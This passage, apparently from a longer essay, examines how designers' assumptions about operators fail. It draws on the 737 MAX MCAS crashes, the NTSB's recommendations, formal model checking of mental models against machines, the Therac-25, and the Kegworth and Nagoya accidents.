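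This statement specifies the cue, the interpretation and the action. It gives the response time as "immediate", which is hard to check, and assumes that every trained crew will respond this way. It does not specify what else the crew would be handling at the time.

### A test without the other alarms

Boeing had pilots try the failure in an engineering simulator, which moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The trim wheel turned, the column grew heavier and the nose went down.

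Boeing wanted to assess how pilots would respond to unintended MCAS activation whatever the cause, so it did not simulate a specific cause, such as a false sensor reading. Its tests therefore left out the other effects of a false reading on the flight deck. A false reading can set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and trigger alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed or altitude readings disagree. When Boeing revised MCAS in 2016 to act at lower speeds, pilots evaluated it again in a motion simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

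Operators' actions depend on what their displays have shown them as well as on their mental models. The simulator pilots saw one problem on their displays, but the airline crews saw several at once, so Boeing could not learn from the test how even pilots with identical mental models would respond to several problems.

### Three crews, one fault

A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. In total, three crews faced a false reading from the left sensor, a stick shaker, disagreeing instruments and repeated nose-down movements.

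| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air, accident flight | Ethiopian Airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between left and right sensors | about 20° | about 20° | about 59° |
| First response to the nose-down movement | Trimmed the nose back up | Trimmed the nose back up | Trimmed the nose partly back up |
| Cutout switches | Disconnected the trim, reconnected it, then disconnected it again | Left the trim connected | Disconnected the trim, then apparently reconnected it |
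| Result | Flew on with manual trim and landed | Crashed | Crashed |

The crew on the earlier Lion Air flight countered several nose-down movements before realising that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the switches to cutout, then back to normal, and the problem returned almost at once. He set them to cutout again and left them there. The crew also went through the checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer.

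The next day's crew also found that their instruments disagreed, and the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which by design kept MCAS from acting. After they raised the flaps, MCAS moved the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew responded to each movement with the trim switches but did not fully counter the last few.

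These pilots responded to heavy controls as Boeing had assumed they would, by re-trimming repeatedly, but they did not go on to the runaway stabilizer procedure. One possible reason is that the stabilizer moved in bursts and the trim switches worked each time. A pilot who pictures a runaway as a stabilizer that won't stop moving could easily think this was a different problem.

On the Ethiopian flight, the first movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to trim against it about twelve seconds after it started. After a second movement, the crew discussed the cutout switches and appear to have used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had reconnected the system. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the nose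 down again.

This crew seem to have reached the diagnosis Boeing expected, and they may have reconnected the trim to relieve the force on the column. Boeing assumed that pilots would both relieve heavy controls and follow the procedure, but in this crew's situation the two conflicted.

The NTSB concluded that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none of their responses, including that of the crew who landed safely, matched the assumptions behind the rating. Boeing had counted on trained crews in general to respond promptly and correctly, and three exceptions are enough to count against that. Three flights are far too few to estimate what share of crews would have coped, however, and the Ethiopian crew had a sensor error about three times as large as those on the other flights. CNN (2019) reported that the NTSB believed certification was not fully considering how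 pilots vary in their behaviour. In AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions and what had happened.

### Where four seconds came from

Boeing's "immediate" can be traced to test flying. FAA guidance tells test pilots to delay their response to certain control failures, to allow for the time an ordinary pilot would take. They wait at least one second for recognition, then one to three seconds before starting to recover. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which examined the certification of the MAX's flight controls in 2019, found that manufacturers seemed to have turned this into a design assumption that the pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. According to GAMA, the review found no studies to support the figures. The review also pointed out that a test pilot knows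 which failure is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight is not expecting one.

The evidence GAMA collects suggests that pilots take longer to respond than the guidance allows. In several FAA studies, private and other general aviation pilots took many seconds, and in some cases many minutes, to recognise a malfunction and respond. In a NASA study, current airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event.

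Test pilots may react faster than the people who will fly the aircraft. *Managing the Unexpected* (Werfelman, 2023) describes a small study of 16 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator, in which airline pilots took an average of about 43 seconds to react to unreliable airspeed and test pilots took about 23. Unreliable airspeed is a different failure from a moving stabilizer, so neither time can be used in an analysis of MCAS. But a designer who timed only test pilots would have set a time limit that many of the airline pilots could not meet. The airline average would also be a poor limit, because it makes no allowance for the slower pilots.

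Manufacturers can check their assumptions about crews against records as well as in simulators. The Volpe Center reviewed 20 records for the FAA to study how crews respond to failures and malfunctions, and reported that pilots regularly encounter such problems in normal operations. These records can't establish precisely what share of crews would respond in a given way to a rare failure, but they can show before an accident that an assumed response is unrealistic.

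### What the NTSB asked for, and what has followed

The NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations that September, numbered A-19-10 to A-19-16:

| Recommendation | What the FAA should do |
|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Make Boeing reconsider every 737 MAX assessment that assumed an immediate and correct response to an uncommanded control input, taking account of all the alerts that could appear, and improve the design, procedures or training where needed |
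| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other US-certified transport aircraft |
| A-19-12 | Tell foreign regulators about A-19-11 and encourage them to review their own processes |
| A-19-13 | Develop ways to validate assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures |
| A-19-14 | Write those methods into its rules and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions it already permits |
| A-19-15 | Develop design standards for tools that show pilots more clearly which failure to deal with first |
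| A-19-16 | Require those tools on transport aircraft |

Indonesia's investigators repeated all seven in their final report, as Sumwalt (2019) told the US Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*.

In 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which bars the FAA from certifying a new airliner design unless the manufacturer has used tests, analysis or other technical methods to make realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. This ban applies only after the FAA issues regulations that follow from an expert review. The Act also requires manufacturers to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience when they evaluate a new aircraft.

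Three years later, GAMA reported that the industry still had no guidance on how to validate a hazard assessment's assumptions about people. The industry has since produced some of this guidance itself. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists methods for predicting crew errors (2024) and choosing representative pilots (2025). The FAA revised its safety assessment rule in August 2024 and has replaced the circular that Boeing followed for the MAX.

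The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* is a notice signed in March 2026. Under it, manufacturers should identify any system that changes the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, a description that fits MCAS. They should also tell the FAA promptly about a design change that could affect an assumption about human factors. The notice does not have the force of law, and the FAA is still working on a binding rule.

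These changes come closest to what the NTSB asked for in A-19-13 and A-19-14, although the NTSB decides whether to close a recommendation. Disclosure lets the regulator see that a design depends on an assumption about pilots, but somebody still has to find out whether the assumption is true.

### Would better training have been enough?

There is a reasonable case for training. The first Lion Air crew met the same fault, used an existing procedure and landed. Pilots also do well on emergencies they have practised. In the NASA study that GAMA cites, all 18 Boeing 747 pilots responded correctly when an emergency matched their training. People can want more training without blaming the crews. At a House hearing described in the Eno Center for Transportation's *FAA Faces Scrutiny and No Concrete Timeline for Return of Boeing*, Njoroge, whose family died in the Ethiopian crash, attacked what he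 called the "fallacy of foreign pilot error" and wanted every pilot to have simulator training before the MAX flew again.

Telling pilots about the fault did not prevent the second crash. On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the repeated nose-down movements and instructed pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew appear to have used the switches and then switched them back to normal. Defenders of training can fairly answer that reading a page in a manual does not prepare pilots as well as practicing in a simulator.

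The harder problem for the training argument is that training covers only the failures somebody has thought of. Boeing had not tested a nose-down movement together with a stick shaker and disagreeing instruments, so it had no reason to put that combination into a course. Javaux's account also suggests that pilots would gradually forget what they learned about a failure that almost none of them ever met.

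The NTSB accepted that training and experience affect how well people respond, but stressed that experts generally agree a design should limit the consequences of any human error. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume a correct response partly because they also had to show that their controls and warnings would minimise crew errors. FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013) similarly calls for equipment that minimises design-related errors and enables crews to detect and manage the ones they still make.

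Better training would probably have improved both crews' chances, but it could not have justified the "major" rating, which depended on almost every crew responding correctly to a combination of warnings that had not been tested with any crew. The NTSB asked for design changes, procedures or training, as needed, to make unexpected responses less likely and less harmful.

### A rule for sorting knowledge

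A designer can take each response assumption, list what the operator would have to know, and decide where that knowledge is to come from.

The designer may assume that operators have a skill or piece of knowledge if everyone who might be at the controls uses it routinely or has recently demonstrated it under realistic conditions. FAA guidance lets manufacturers assume that a qualified crew has had training and a check on the equipment, but a check is good evidence only for the situations it included. The list of assumed skills and knowledge should also be short. *Five Common Design Errors and How to Avoid Them* (Sherry, Polson and Feary, 2001) argues that the robustness of cockpit automation depends on how many action sequences pilots have to memorise.

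If operators rarely use a piece of information, or are likely to confuse it with something similar, the system must show it when they need it. This works only if they have time to notice the information, read it and act while every other alarm from the same fault is going off.

When a mistake could lead to an unacceptable state, the design must not rely on the operator's response if there isn't enough time for it, if the fault hides the cue or buries it among other warnings, or if some operators may never have heard of the function. The same rule applies to any response the designer cannot confidently classify.

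On the MAX, Boeing could assume that pilots knew how to use trim to relieve a heavy control column, and all three crews did so. The aircraft could have shown them that one sensor was causing several of their alerts. But the design should not have depended on a crew working out within seconds, with the stick shaker going, that they had to disconnect the trim and leave it disconnected.

When the syringe holds the wrong strength, the pump can show the strength it has on record for the nurse to compare with the label. If the label is wrong too, the only cue left is the patient's drowsiness, which can have several causes after an operation. The hospital would do better to stock the drug in a single strength.

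## Checking a design against a range of mental models

Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel and Asaf Degani of NASA analysed an airliner autopilot that, when the crew enter a lower altitude during a climb, may either descend to it or keep climbing. The displays don't show which it will do, so even a pilot who knows about both possibilities has to guess.

If a system must show operators certain information, its designer needs to check that it does so in every situation the machine can get into. This is hard to check by reading the specification, because a failure may appear only after a particular sequence of events. A computer can do the check if someone first describes both the machine and the operator's mental model as *state machines*, which list the states something can be in and the rules for how each event moves it from one state to another.

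### Running the machine and the mental model in step

Suppose a nurse believes that the infusion pump keeps its unit after any stop, when in fact it returns to mL/h if someone switches it off and on. The pump and her model both start in mL/h, and the computer applies each event to both:

| Event | Pump | Nurse's model |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse selects mg/h | mg/h | mg/h |
| Nurse pauses and restarts the infusion | mg/h | mg/h |
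| Nurse switches the pump off and on | mL/h | mg/h |

After the third event, the pump and the nurse's model disagree. To find every such disagreement, the computer tries every event from every pair of states it has reached, adds any new pairs to its list, and stops when there are none left to add. With two units in each, there can be at most four pairs.

Computer scientists call this kind of exhaustive search *model checking*. "Model" here means any formal description of a system, including descriptions of both the pump and the nurse's idea of it.

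The result also depends on what the nurse sees. If the pump requires her to confirm the unit when it restarts, that confirmation becomes another event in her model and brings the model back into agreement with the pump.

Heymann and Degani look for three kinds of fault:

- In an *error state*, the operator's model has the machine in one mode while it is really in another. The nurse reaches one when she switches the pump off and on.
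- In a *restricting state*, the operator can cause a mode change that the model leaves out. A nurse who thinks every pump uses milligrams doesn't know that the unit key can put this one in mL/h.
- In an *augmenting state*, the model includes a mode change that the machine will not make. A nurse may expect the pump to stop itself when the dose is too high, but in mL/h it has no such check.

Bredereke and Lankenau use a stricter mathematical comparison for much the same purpose. The machine must never do anything that the operator's model rules out, or fail to do something that the model requires. In their example, after someone dials a number, a telephone must give either a ringing tone or a busy tone, and it must not start ringing itself. The caller's model allows for either tone, but silence would surprise the caller.

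### A transmission with eight states

Heymann and Degani demonstrate their method on a vehicle transmission with three modes, Low, Medium and High. The modes contain eight states: low-1, low-2 and low-3, medium-1 and medium-2, and high-1, high-2 and high-3. The transmission moves between the states within a mode automatically, and the driver pushes a lever to shift up or down. An upshift leads to Medium from low-1 or low-2, but to High from low-3. The driver needs to know the current mode and be able to predict the next one.

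The obvious display, with one indication for each of the three modes, fails because when it shows Low, the next upshift could lead to Medium or High. The driver can't tell which from the display, just as the pilots couldn't predict the autopilot's next mode from theirs.

A designer might then split Low into two parts. The display shows the first part when the vehicle starts and changes to the second after an automatic shift. According to the manual, an upshift leads from the first part to Medium and from the second to High.

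| Event | Transmission | Driver's model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | low-1 | Low, first part |
| Automatic shift | low-2 | Low, second part |
| Driver shifts up | medium-1 | High |

This display reaches the error state "medium-1, High" in two steps. If the transmission had made one more automatic shift, to low-3, the driver would have been right. A test driver who tried the lever only in low-1 and low-3 would have found nothing wrong.

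### How many indications are enough?

Heymann and Degani find a display that works by asking which states can safely share an indication. They start with the 28 pairs that eight states form and remove every pair the driver must be able to tell apart.

| Pairs of states | Number | Can they share an indication? |
|---|---|---|
| States in two different modes | 21 | No, the driver must know the current mode |
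| low-3 with low-1 or low-2 | 2 | No, an upshift leads to High from one and Medium from the other |
| low-1 with low-2 | 1 | No, one automatic shift turns them into low-2 and low-3 |
| medium-1 with medium-2, and any two High states | 4 | Yes |

Only four compatible pairs remain. The two Medium states can share an indication, and so can the three High states, but each Low state needs its own. The driver therefore needs five indications.

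The third row is the least obvious, since low-1 and low-2 respond to the lever in the same way. If a display used one light for both and another for low-3, the driver would always know what pushing the lever would do at that moment, but could not predict whether the next automatic shift would change the light. The method requires the driver's model to predict that too. Showing low-2 separately has some practical value, because a driver who sees that the transmission is in low-2 knows that the lever's effect may be about to change.

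Bredereke and Lankenau report that Heymann and Degani also have an algorithm that automatically generates the interface and the matching information for the user manual. The designer therefore does not have to propose and test one display after another.

### Changing the transmission instead of the display

Five indications are enough for a driver who reads them all and remembers what each one means. The calculation below extends the example to other drivers and is not one of Heymann and Degani's results.

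Suppose a driver merges the three Low indications into a single rule that an upshift from Low leads to Medium. Javaux's account of how people simplify suggests that drivers would do this, because the indications look alike and two of the three follow the rule. The rule holds in low-1 and low-2. In low-3, the driver shifts up expecting Medium, but the transmission goes to High, even though the display correctly shows low-3. Adding a sixth indication would not help this driver, who already ignores the differences among three of the five.

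If the designer changes the transmission so that every upshift from Low leads to Medium, the 21 pairs of states from different modes still need separate indications. But the driver no longer needs to distinguish low-3 from low-1 and low-2, and therefore no longer needs to distinguish low-1 from low-2 either. All seven pairs within a mode are now compatible, so three indications are enough. The merged rule is correct, and the simple display that failed on the original transmission now works.

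One drawback of this change is that a driver in low-3 has to push the lever twice to reach High. Another is that a driver who learned on the original transmission may still expect to go straight from Low to High. The designer can find this mismatch by running the same search with the old mental model and the new machine. Rushby suggests doing this for pilots who move between aircraft types. Checking a mental model of the Airbus A320 against the actual A340 would show which differences their conversion training should cover.

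### From a disagreement to an unacceptable state

A designer can find every disagreement without learning which ones are dangerous. The tolerance requirement is about whether people with different mental models can bring the system into an unacceptable state, so the search needs a slightly different stopping rule.

Let *q* be the current state of an operator's mental model *m*. The computer starts from each permitted pair (*x*, *q*) and tries every action in Π*ₘ*, the actions a person with that model might take, together with every disturbance in *D*. It updates *x* and *q* after each step. If it finds a pair in which *x* is in *U*, it reports the sequence of events that led there. If it runs out of new pairs without reaching *U*, the design is tolerant of *m*. The designer repeats the search for every *m* in *M*.

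For the pump, the search soon finds a dangerous sequence. The nurse selects mg/h, switches the pump off and on, types 10 and presses start. The drug then flows at 50 mg/h, over the 15 mg/h maximum. If the designer adds a function that caps the flow at 15 mg/h in either unit, the nurse can still reach the error state, but the search no longer finds a sequence that leads from it to an overdose.

This kind of search can check many mental models if the machine is small. A driver's model with five states and a transmission with eight form at most 40 pairs of states, so a hundred such models would produce at most 4,000 pairs. Writing a hundred believable models would take much longer than checking them.

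### Rushby's design loop

Rushby thinks designers can avoid much of that work. He proposes a loop that doesn't require them to interview any operators:

1. Write a formal description of the automation.
2. Write an initial mental model, based on the instruction manual or on the design itself.
3. Check the model against the automation. If they don't match, change the design and the model, and check again.
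4. Simplify the model in the two ways that Javaux describes.
5. Check the simplified model. If it fails, change the design and go back to the start.

The transmission with five indications would pass the third step, because a complete and accurate model of it exists. It would fail the fifth step if the simplified model merged the Low states. The changed transmission would pass both. Rushby also suggests treating a large number of states in the simplest adequate model as a sign that the system is too complex for people to operate reliably. The change to the transmission reduces that number from five to three.

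The mental models in this loop are generic. The designer builds them from what the operator can see, the manual, and the assumption that people expect simple, regular rules. Rushby accepts that extracting individual operators' models is difficult and expensive, but thinks it is unnecessary. He blames most reported surprises on designs that no plausible model could fit, and a generic model is enough to expose those designs.

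He and his colleagues tried this on the autopilots of three aircraft, the MD-88, the A320 and the Boeing 737. Each time, checking the autopilot against a plausible mental model exposed exactly the scenarios that had led to reported surprises. In one of the best-known cases, an MD-88 was supposed to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. The captain had armed the autopilot's capture mode to do this, but adjusting the vertical speed disarmed it without the captain's knowledge, and the aircraft climbed past 5,000 feet.

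### Can designers really skip the interviews?

Bredereke and Lankenau give further reasons to use generic models. People learn and forget, so the mental model an interview describes may change within a month. While people work, they concentrate on the knowledge they think is relevant, which may not be what they describe when asked. Even an imperfect model is useful, because a confusion that shows up in it might happen to real operators.

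The three autopilot studies are weaker support for the claim that bad designs cause *most* surprises. In all three, the researchers already knew what had gone wrong. Bredereke and Lankenau also found that almost all the published case studies of mode confusion were from aviation, and several groups had analysed the same MD-88 problem. A few famous autopilots are not enough to estimate how often bad design causes surprises in hospitals or private cars.

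Evidence also suggests that people's understanding differs even when an accurate one is possible. In the study by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, for each automation event, some pilots could explain it fully and others could not. The Strasbourg crash is another difficult case for Rushby, because a pilot could easily form an accurate model of an autopilot that descends either at a set speed or at a set angle. The crew probably confused the two because they were busy with a late change to their path.

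Hourizi and Johnson, as summarised by Bredereke and Lankenau, raise another objection. They argue that surprises also come from gaps in what people know about the task, and from a tendency to notice whatever confirms the mode they think the machine is in. A check that assumes people read the display correctly will miss the second problem.

The most serious gap for the designer is that the generic models leave out beliefs operators bring from elsewhere. Rushby's loop starts with a correct model and simplifies it, so it can only produce beliefs that are simpler versions of the truth. It cannot produce the valve theory of the thermostat, which people carry over from taps and gas pedals, or the nurse's belief, brought from another ward, that every pump uses milligrams.

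So the loop is a good first test, and a design that fails it needs to change before anyone spends money on interviews. To cover more of *M*, the designer can add models drawn from earlier versions of the machine, competing products, incident reports, and the beliefs in the STPA table. The belief that "the number on a pump is always milligrams" is easy to write as a state machine because it has only one state. Rushby suggests giving the mental model selected faulty behaviours to see what they lead to. He writes only that he hopes the loop will reduce the number and severity of human factors problems.

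### What no operator could know

One check doesn't require any list of mental models. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) uses a definition of knowledge from logic, in which an operator knows a fact only if it is true in every situation that would look the same to them. For example, a driver whose low-brake-fluid light is off doesn't know that there is enough fluid if the light might be broken, because a working light with enough fluid looks the same as a broken light with too little.

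More formally, let *o*(*s*) be all the information available to the operator when the system is in state *s*. The operator knows a fact in state *s* if it is true in every possible state *s*′ for which *o*(*s*′) = *o*(*s*). Like *h*, the function *o* merges different conditions, but *h* merges them because of what one person's mental model leaves out, while *o* merges them for everyone who uses that interface.

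By itself, this definition credits operators with far too much. It treats people as if they knew everything that follows logically from what they see, in which case a chess player would know the result of a game after the first move. Moses and Shamo therefore also define a more limited kind of knowledge, which an operator builds in three steps:

- The operator reads what the interface shows, such as a speed of 40 mph just after a 25 mph sign.
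- The operator draws immediate conclusions, such as that 40 is more than 25.
- The operator applies a fixed set of rules from training or experience, such as "driving over the limit can lead to a ticket".

The operator can use each rule only once and can't feed its result into another rule. Moses and Shamo chose this restriction because people who supervise a changing system have little time for long chains of reasoning.

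They then set two requirements. The operator's knowledge is *sound* if everything the operator concludes is true. It is *adequate* if it is sound and the operator can also tell whenever the system is in a bad state. Their example of inadequate knowledge is an aircraft with a single light to show that the wheels are up. When the light is off, the wheels could be locked down for landing or still moving, and the pilot can't tell which.

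Moses and Shamo prove that if an operator's limited knowledge is sound, an operator with unlimited reasoning ability would also know everything the first operator knows. So if a perfect reasoner could not detect a bad state from the information available, no real operator can reliably detect it either, whatever their training or mental model. In that case, the designer has to change the machine or what it shows.

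### The Therac-25

Moses and Shamo apply this to the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator finished entering the treatment data, then went back and changed it so quickly that the machine never registered the change. The screen showed the new values, but the machine treated the patient using the old ones.

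The proof compares two histories. In the first, the operator enters the data, the machine processes it, the operator edits it, and the machine processes the edit. In the second, the operator edits the data while the machine is processing the original, and the machine never processes the edit. In both, the operator then sees the edited values and a ready signal, and starts the treatment. The operator has the same information from that point in both histories, but the treatment is correct in the first and wrong in the second. Since the operator can't know which history has occurred, no mental model could have made their knowledge adequate.

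An operator who distrusted the machine and refused to treat after any edit would have avoided these accidents, but would also have turned away patients whose treatment was correctly set up. A hospital that didn't know about the fault could hardly have expected its staff to do this.

Moses and Shamo propose that an edit should block any further action and turn the ready indicator red until the machine has processed the new values. They prove that with this change the operator's knowledge can be sound and adequate. The proposal combines a display that shows the operator when to wait with a limit function that prevents treatment from starting even if the operator overlooks the display.

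The example shows that the method can explain a fault that investigators had already found. Moses and Shamo acknowledge that the problem was neatly bounded and had known causes. It is less clear how well the method would work on a new machine whose faults nobody has identified. Their analysis also assumes that the operator notices and understands everything on the screen, and that the machine doesn't break down. Operators can learn what they need to know from a display that passes this check, but they may still fail to do so.

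### Where the search runs out

The number of states grows very quickly as a machine becomes more complicated. A panel with 30 two-position switches has 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible settings, and timers and sensors add more states. Because of this *state explosion* problem, analysts usually have to check a simplified version of the machine. If the simplification leaves out a transition that misleads operators, the check will not detect it.

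More realistic models of people are harder to check exhaustively because they are more complex. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) compares models that list the steps of an operator's task with models that also represent how the operator thinks. Models that represent thinking can produce errors for natural reasons, such as a memory lapse, while the analyst has to add errors to task models by hand. An analyst can simulate the more complex models instead of checking them exhaustively, but a simulation tests only the cases that somebody runs.

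Wang and Pinto also found that few methods could handle uncertainty and that very little work addressed what operators know and believe. They describe extracting an accurate mental model from a person as an unsolved challenge. A proof that a design is safe for a given mental model is therefore useful only to the extent that evidence shows people hold that model.

Many quantities that matter for safety, such as altitude and blood sugar, vary continuously instead of falling into a short list of states. Analysts can divide them into bands, or estimate the *reach set*, all the states the system could get into from given starting conditions. *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS* (2026), which discusses automatic blood glucose control and autonomous cars, warns that these estimates are approximate and leave some cases uncertain. Such cases may be rare, but people use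 these systems for years. If an uncertain case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on any given day, it would have about a 31% chance of occurring at least once in ten years.

A component that learns from data raises a further difficulty, because it may have no written rules that an analyst can turn into a small state machine. If it keeps learning after the check, the proof applies only to the version that was checked. The designer can still prove properties of an ordinary limit function placed around the component, provided the limit works whatever the component does.

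### Recent work with models of people

In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) try to build a model of the person that is realistic but small enough to check. They start with a detailed simulation of how a driver perceives, remembers and decides. A learning algorithm feeds the simulation different sequences of events and builds a small state machine that responds in nearly the same way. In their example, a driver follows another car on a single-lane road. The algorithm sorts the gap between the cars into four levels and produces a machine with 13 states and 52 transitions.

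A second program then treats the situation as a game. The automation makes some of the moves, and the driver, the other car and the sensor errors determine the rest. The program searches for a strategy that keeps the automation out of bad states whatever the other moves are. The resulting controller does not intervene when the gap is safe, gives the driver a hint when the risk rises, and brakes when the risk becomes critical.

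The guarantee is fairly narrow. It ensures only that the following car never passes the position of the car in front, which is much weaker than keeping a safe distance. It also depends on real drivers behaving like the 13-state machine. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose testing the controller against the full simulated driver and refining the machine whenever the test fails, but had not yet applied this refinement in their example.

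The simulation also uses only one driver. Its settings for memory, reaction time and preferred following distance are adjustable, so a team could create several drivers and look for a controller that works for all of them. That would cover differences in how people drive, but not in what they believe about the automation. One driver may think a hint means the car is about to brake by itself, while another may take it as a request to brake. The designer would have to add those beliefs to the model separately.

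Research on diabetes care has come closer to checking a system against several kinds of people. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of methods that calculate how likely a system is to reach a given state, describes a study that used machine learning to find typical patterns of patient behaviour in clinical data. The researchers then calculated how each pattern affected a patient's blood sugar, and found that patients could improve their blood sugar significantly by switching to a different pattern.

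A designer could use the same approach to estimate *q*ₘ, the chance that a person with a given mental model brings the system into an unacceptable state, and take *p*ₘ, the share of people with that model, from the same data. But mental models can't simply be read off from patterns of behaviour, because people can behave the same way for different reasons. Two patients may skip the same dose, one because she thinks the device will make up for it and the other because he forgot. They would show the same pattern, but a clearer explanation of the device might help only the first.

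## Helping different operators reach the same judgement of a situation

Two nurses can read the same infusion rate on a pump and still disagree about why the patient is drowsy. They differ in their *situation assessment*, the process by which an operator decides what state the system is in and how it will change.

### How people judge a situation

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, describes three levels of awareness: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. Two competent operators can differ at any of these levels.

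Operators may not perceive the same facts. Baxter, Besnard and Riley write in *Cognitive Mismatches in the Cockpit* that pilots have too many variables to check them all, so they learn which ones usually predict the aircraft's state and watch those. People also scan a screen differently. In the eye-tracking study *Field Dependence-Independence and Eye Movement Patterns*, people who scored as "field dependent" on a hidden-figures test moved their eyes more often and in a less orderly way than other participants. One nurse may therefore read the flow in mg/h while another reads only the number somebody typed.

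Both nurses may read 50 mg/h and still understand it differently. One knows that the doctor ordered 10, while the other has just come on shift and assumes the doctor raised the dose. Even if both recognise an overdose, one may expect the pump to stop itself and so see no reason to hurry, while the other may expect the patient's breathing to slow within minutes.

Endsley's levels describe what an operator needs to know, but experienced people often seem to reach a judgement in one step. Gary Klein, one of the researchers behind ShadowBox Training's study of petrochemical operators, found that fire commanders rarely compare several options. A commander recognises a fire as a familiar kind and so has a sense of what to expect, which cues matter and what usually works. The commander imagines carrying out the usual action and, if it seems likely to work, goes ahead.

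Judging a situation by recognising a familiar pattern is fast, and it works well when the pattern is the right one. But people recognise what they have met before. A nurse from a surgical ward has seen hundreds of patients drowsy from anaesthetic, and a nurse from a pain clinic may have seen several drowsy from too much painkiller. Faced with the same drowsy patient, they could confidently reach different judgements within seconds, without either being careless.

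Jens Rasmussen, who described how work drifts towards the boundary of safety, distinguished three kinds of behaviour:

- *Skill-based* behaviour is a smooth, automatic response to what a person sees, such as steering along a bend.
- *Rule-based* behaviour matches a familiar sign to a stored rule.
- *Knowledge-based* behaviour is slower reasoning about how the system works, which people need when no rule fits.

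Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, give an example from air traffic control. When a slow and a fast aircraft are on crossing paths, controllers commonly steer the slow one behind the fast one. One controller may apply this rule on sight, while another works through the geometry. Both will give the same instruction unless a third aircraft is in the way, in which case only the second controller is likely to change it.

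Rasmussen and Vicente (1989), in *Coping with human errors through system design*, argue that many human errors come from interference between the models and rules a person already has. They do not regard errors as random events that better training could remove, and they conclude that designers should concentrate on controlling the effects of errors and helping people recover from them.

### Kegworth

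On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 flying from London to Belfast. The aircraft shook and smoke reached the flight deck. The pilots decided that the right engine was failing. The captain thought that the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin and that the right engine supplied most of the cabin's air.

The pilots disconnected the autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically, and throttled back the right engine. The shaking and smoke diminished, so they shut that engine down. About twenty minutes after the blade broke, on the approach to East Midlands Airport, the left engine lost power. The aircraft hit a motorway embankment near Kegworth, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

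The shaking had actually eased because, with the autothrottle disconnected, the damaged left engine settled at slightly lower power and ran more smoothly. Besnard, Greathead and Baxter (2004) use the crash to explain how a coincidence can strengthen a wrong mental model. When one event follows another as an operator expects, the operator may assume the first caused the second and become more confident in the model behind the expectation.

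Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the pilots first thought that either engine was equally likely to be at fault. Suppose they also thought that throttling back the right engine had a 90% chance of stopping the shaking if that engine was at fault, but only a 10% chance if the left one was. When the shaking stopped, they could reasonably have been 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, sure that the right engine was at fault.

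A pilot who knew that disconnecting the autothrottle could calm the left engine might have put the second chance at 80%. The same observation would then have justified only about 53% confidence, or 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8). Both pilots would have reasoned correctly from what they knew, but the other pilot's mental model left out the connection between the autothrottle and the left engine.

Some evidence contradicted the pilots' diagnosis that the right engine was at fault. The left engine's vibration reading stayed high for several minutes, but it appeared on a small dial with no alarm, and the captain did not usually check vibration gauges, which had been unreliable on older aircraft. Some people in the cabin had seen flames from the left engine and heard the captain announce that the right engine was at fault, but nobody told the pilots about the flames. The captain later began to review what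 had happened, but a radio call interrupted him.

### Showing operators evidence that they are wrong

Operators who feel sure of a diagnosis have little reason to look for evidence against it, so the display has to show that evidence where they are already looking. The 737's display, for example, could have shown both engines' vibration readings prominently whenever a pilot began to shut one engine down. The British investigators recommended an alert to draw pilots' attention to a vibration indicator when it reached its maximum.

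Baxter and colleagues use the term *cognitive mismatch* for a gap between the pilot's mental model and how the system is working. A mismatch may be real, or the pilot may wrongly think there is one, which is a false alarm. Pilots may also fail to detect a real mismatch, as happened at Kegworth. Designers aim for pilots to detect every real mismatch in time to recover, with no false alarms.

More alerts will not necessarily help operators reach the same judgement. Baxter and colleagues describe CASSY, an assistant that infers what pilots are trying to do and warns them about errors. In trials, it detected all the pilots' errors, and 94% of its inferences about their intentions were correct. At that rate, if it made 50 inferences during a flight, about three would be wrong, and any of those might lead a crew to doubt a correct decision.

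Noticing an error is not always enough either. In 1994, the first officer of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya in Japan accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which applies full power and makes the aircraft climb. The captain noticed five seconds later and called for it to be switched off, but the crew left it on and tried to force the nose down. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Baxter and colleagues note that an alert about the mode would not have prevented the crash, because the captain already knew the mode was on. The crew did not clearly understand how the automation was counteracting their inputs.

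### Ecological interface design

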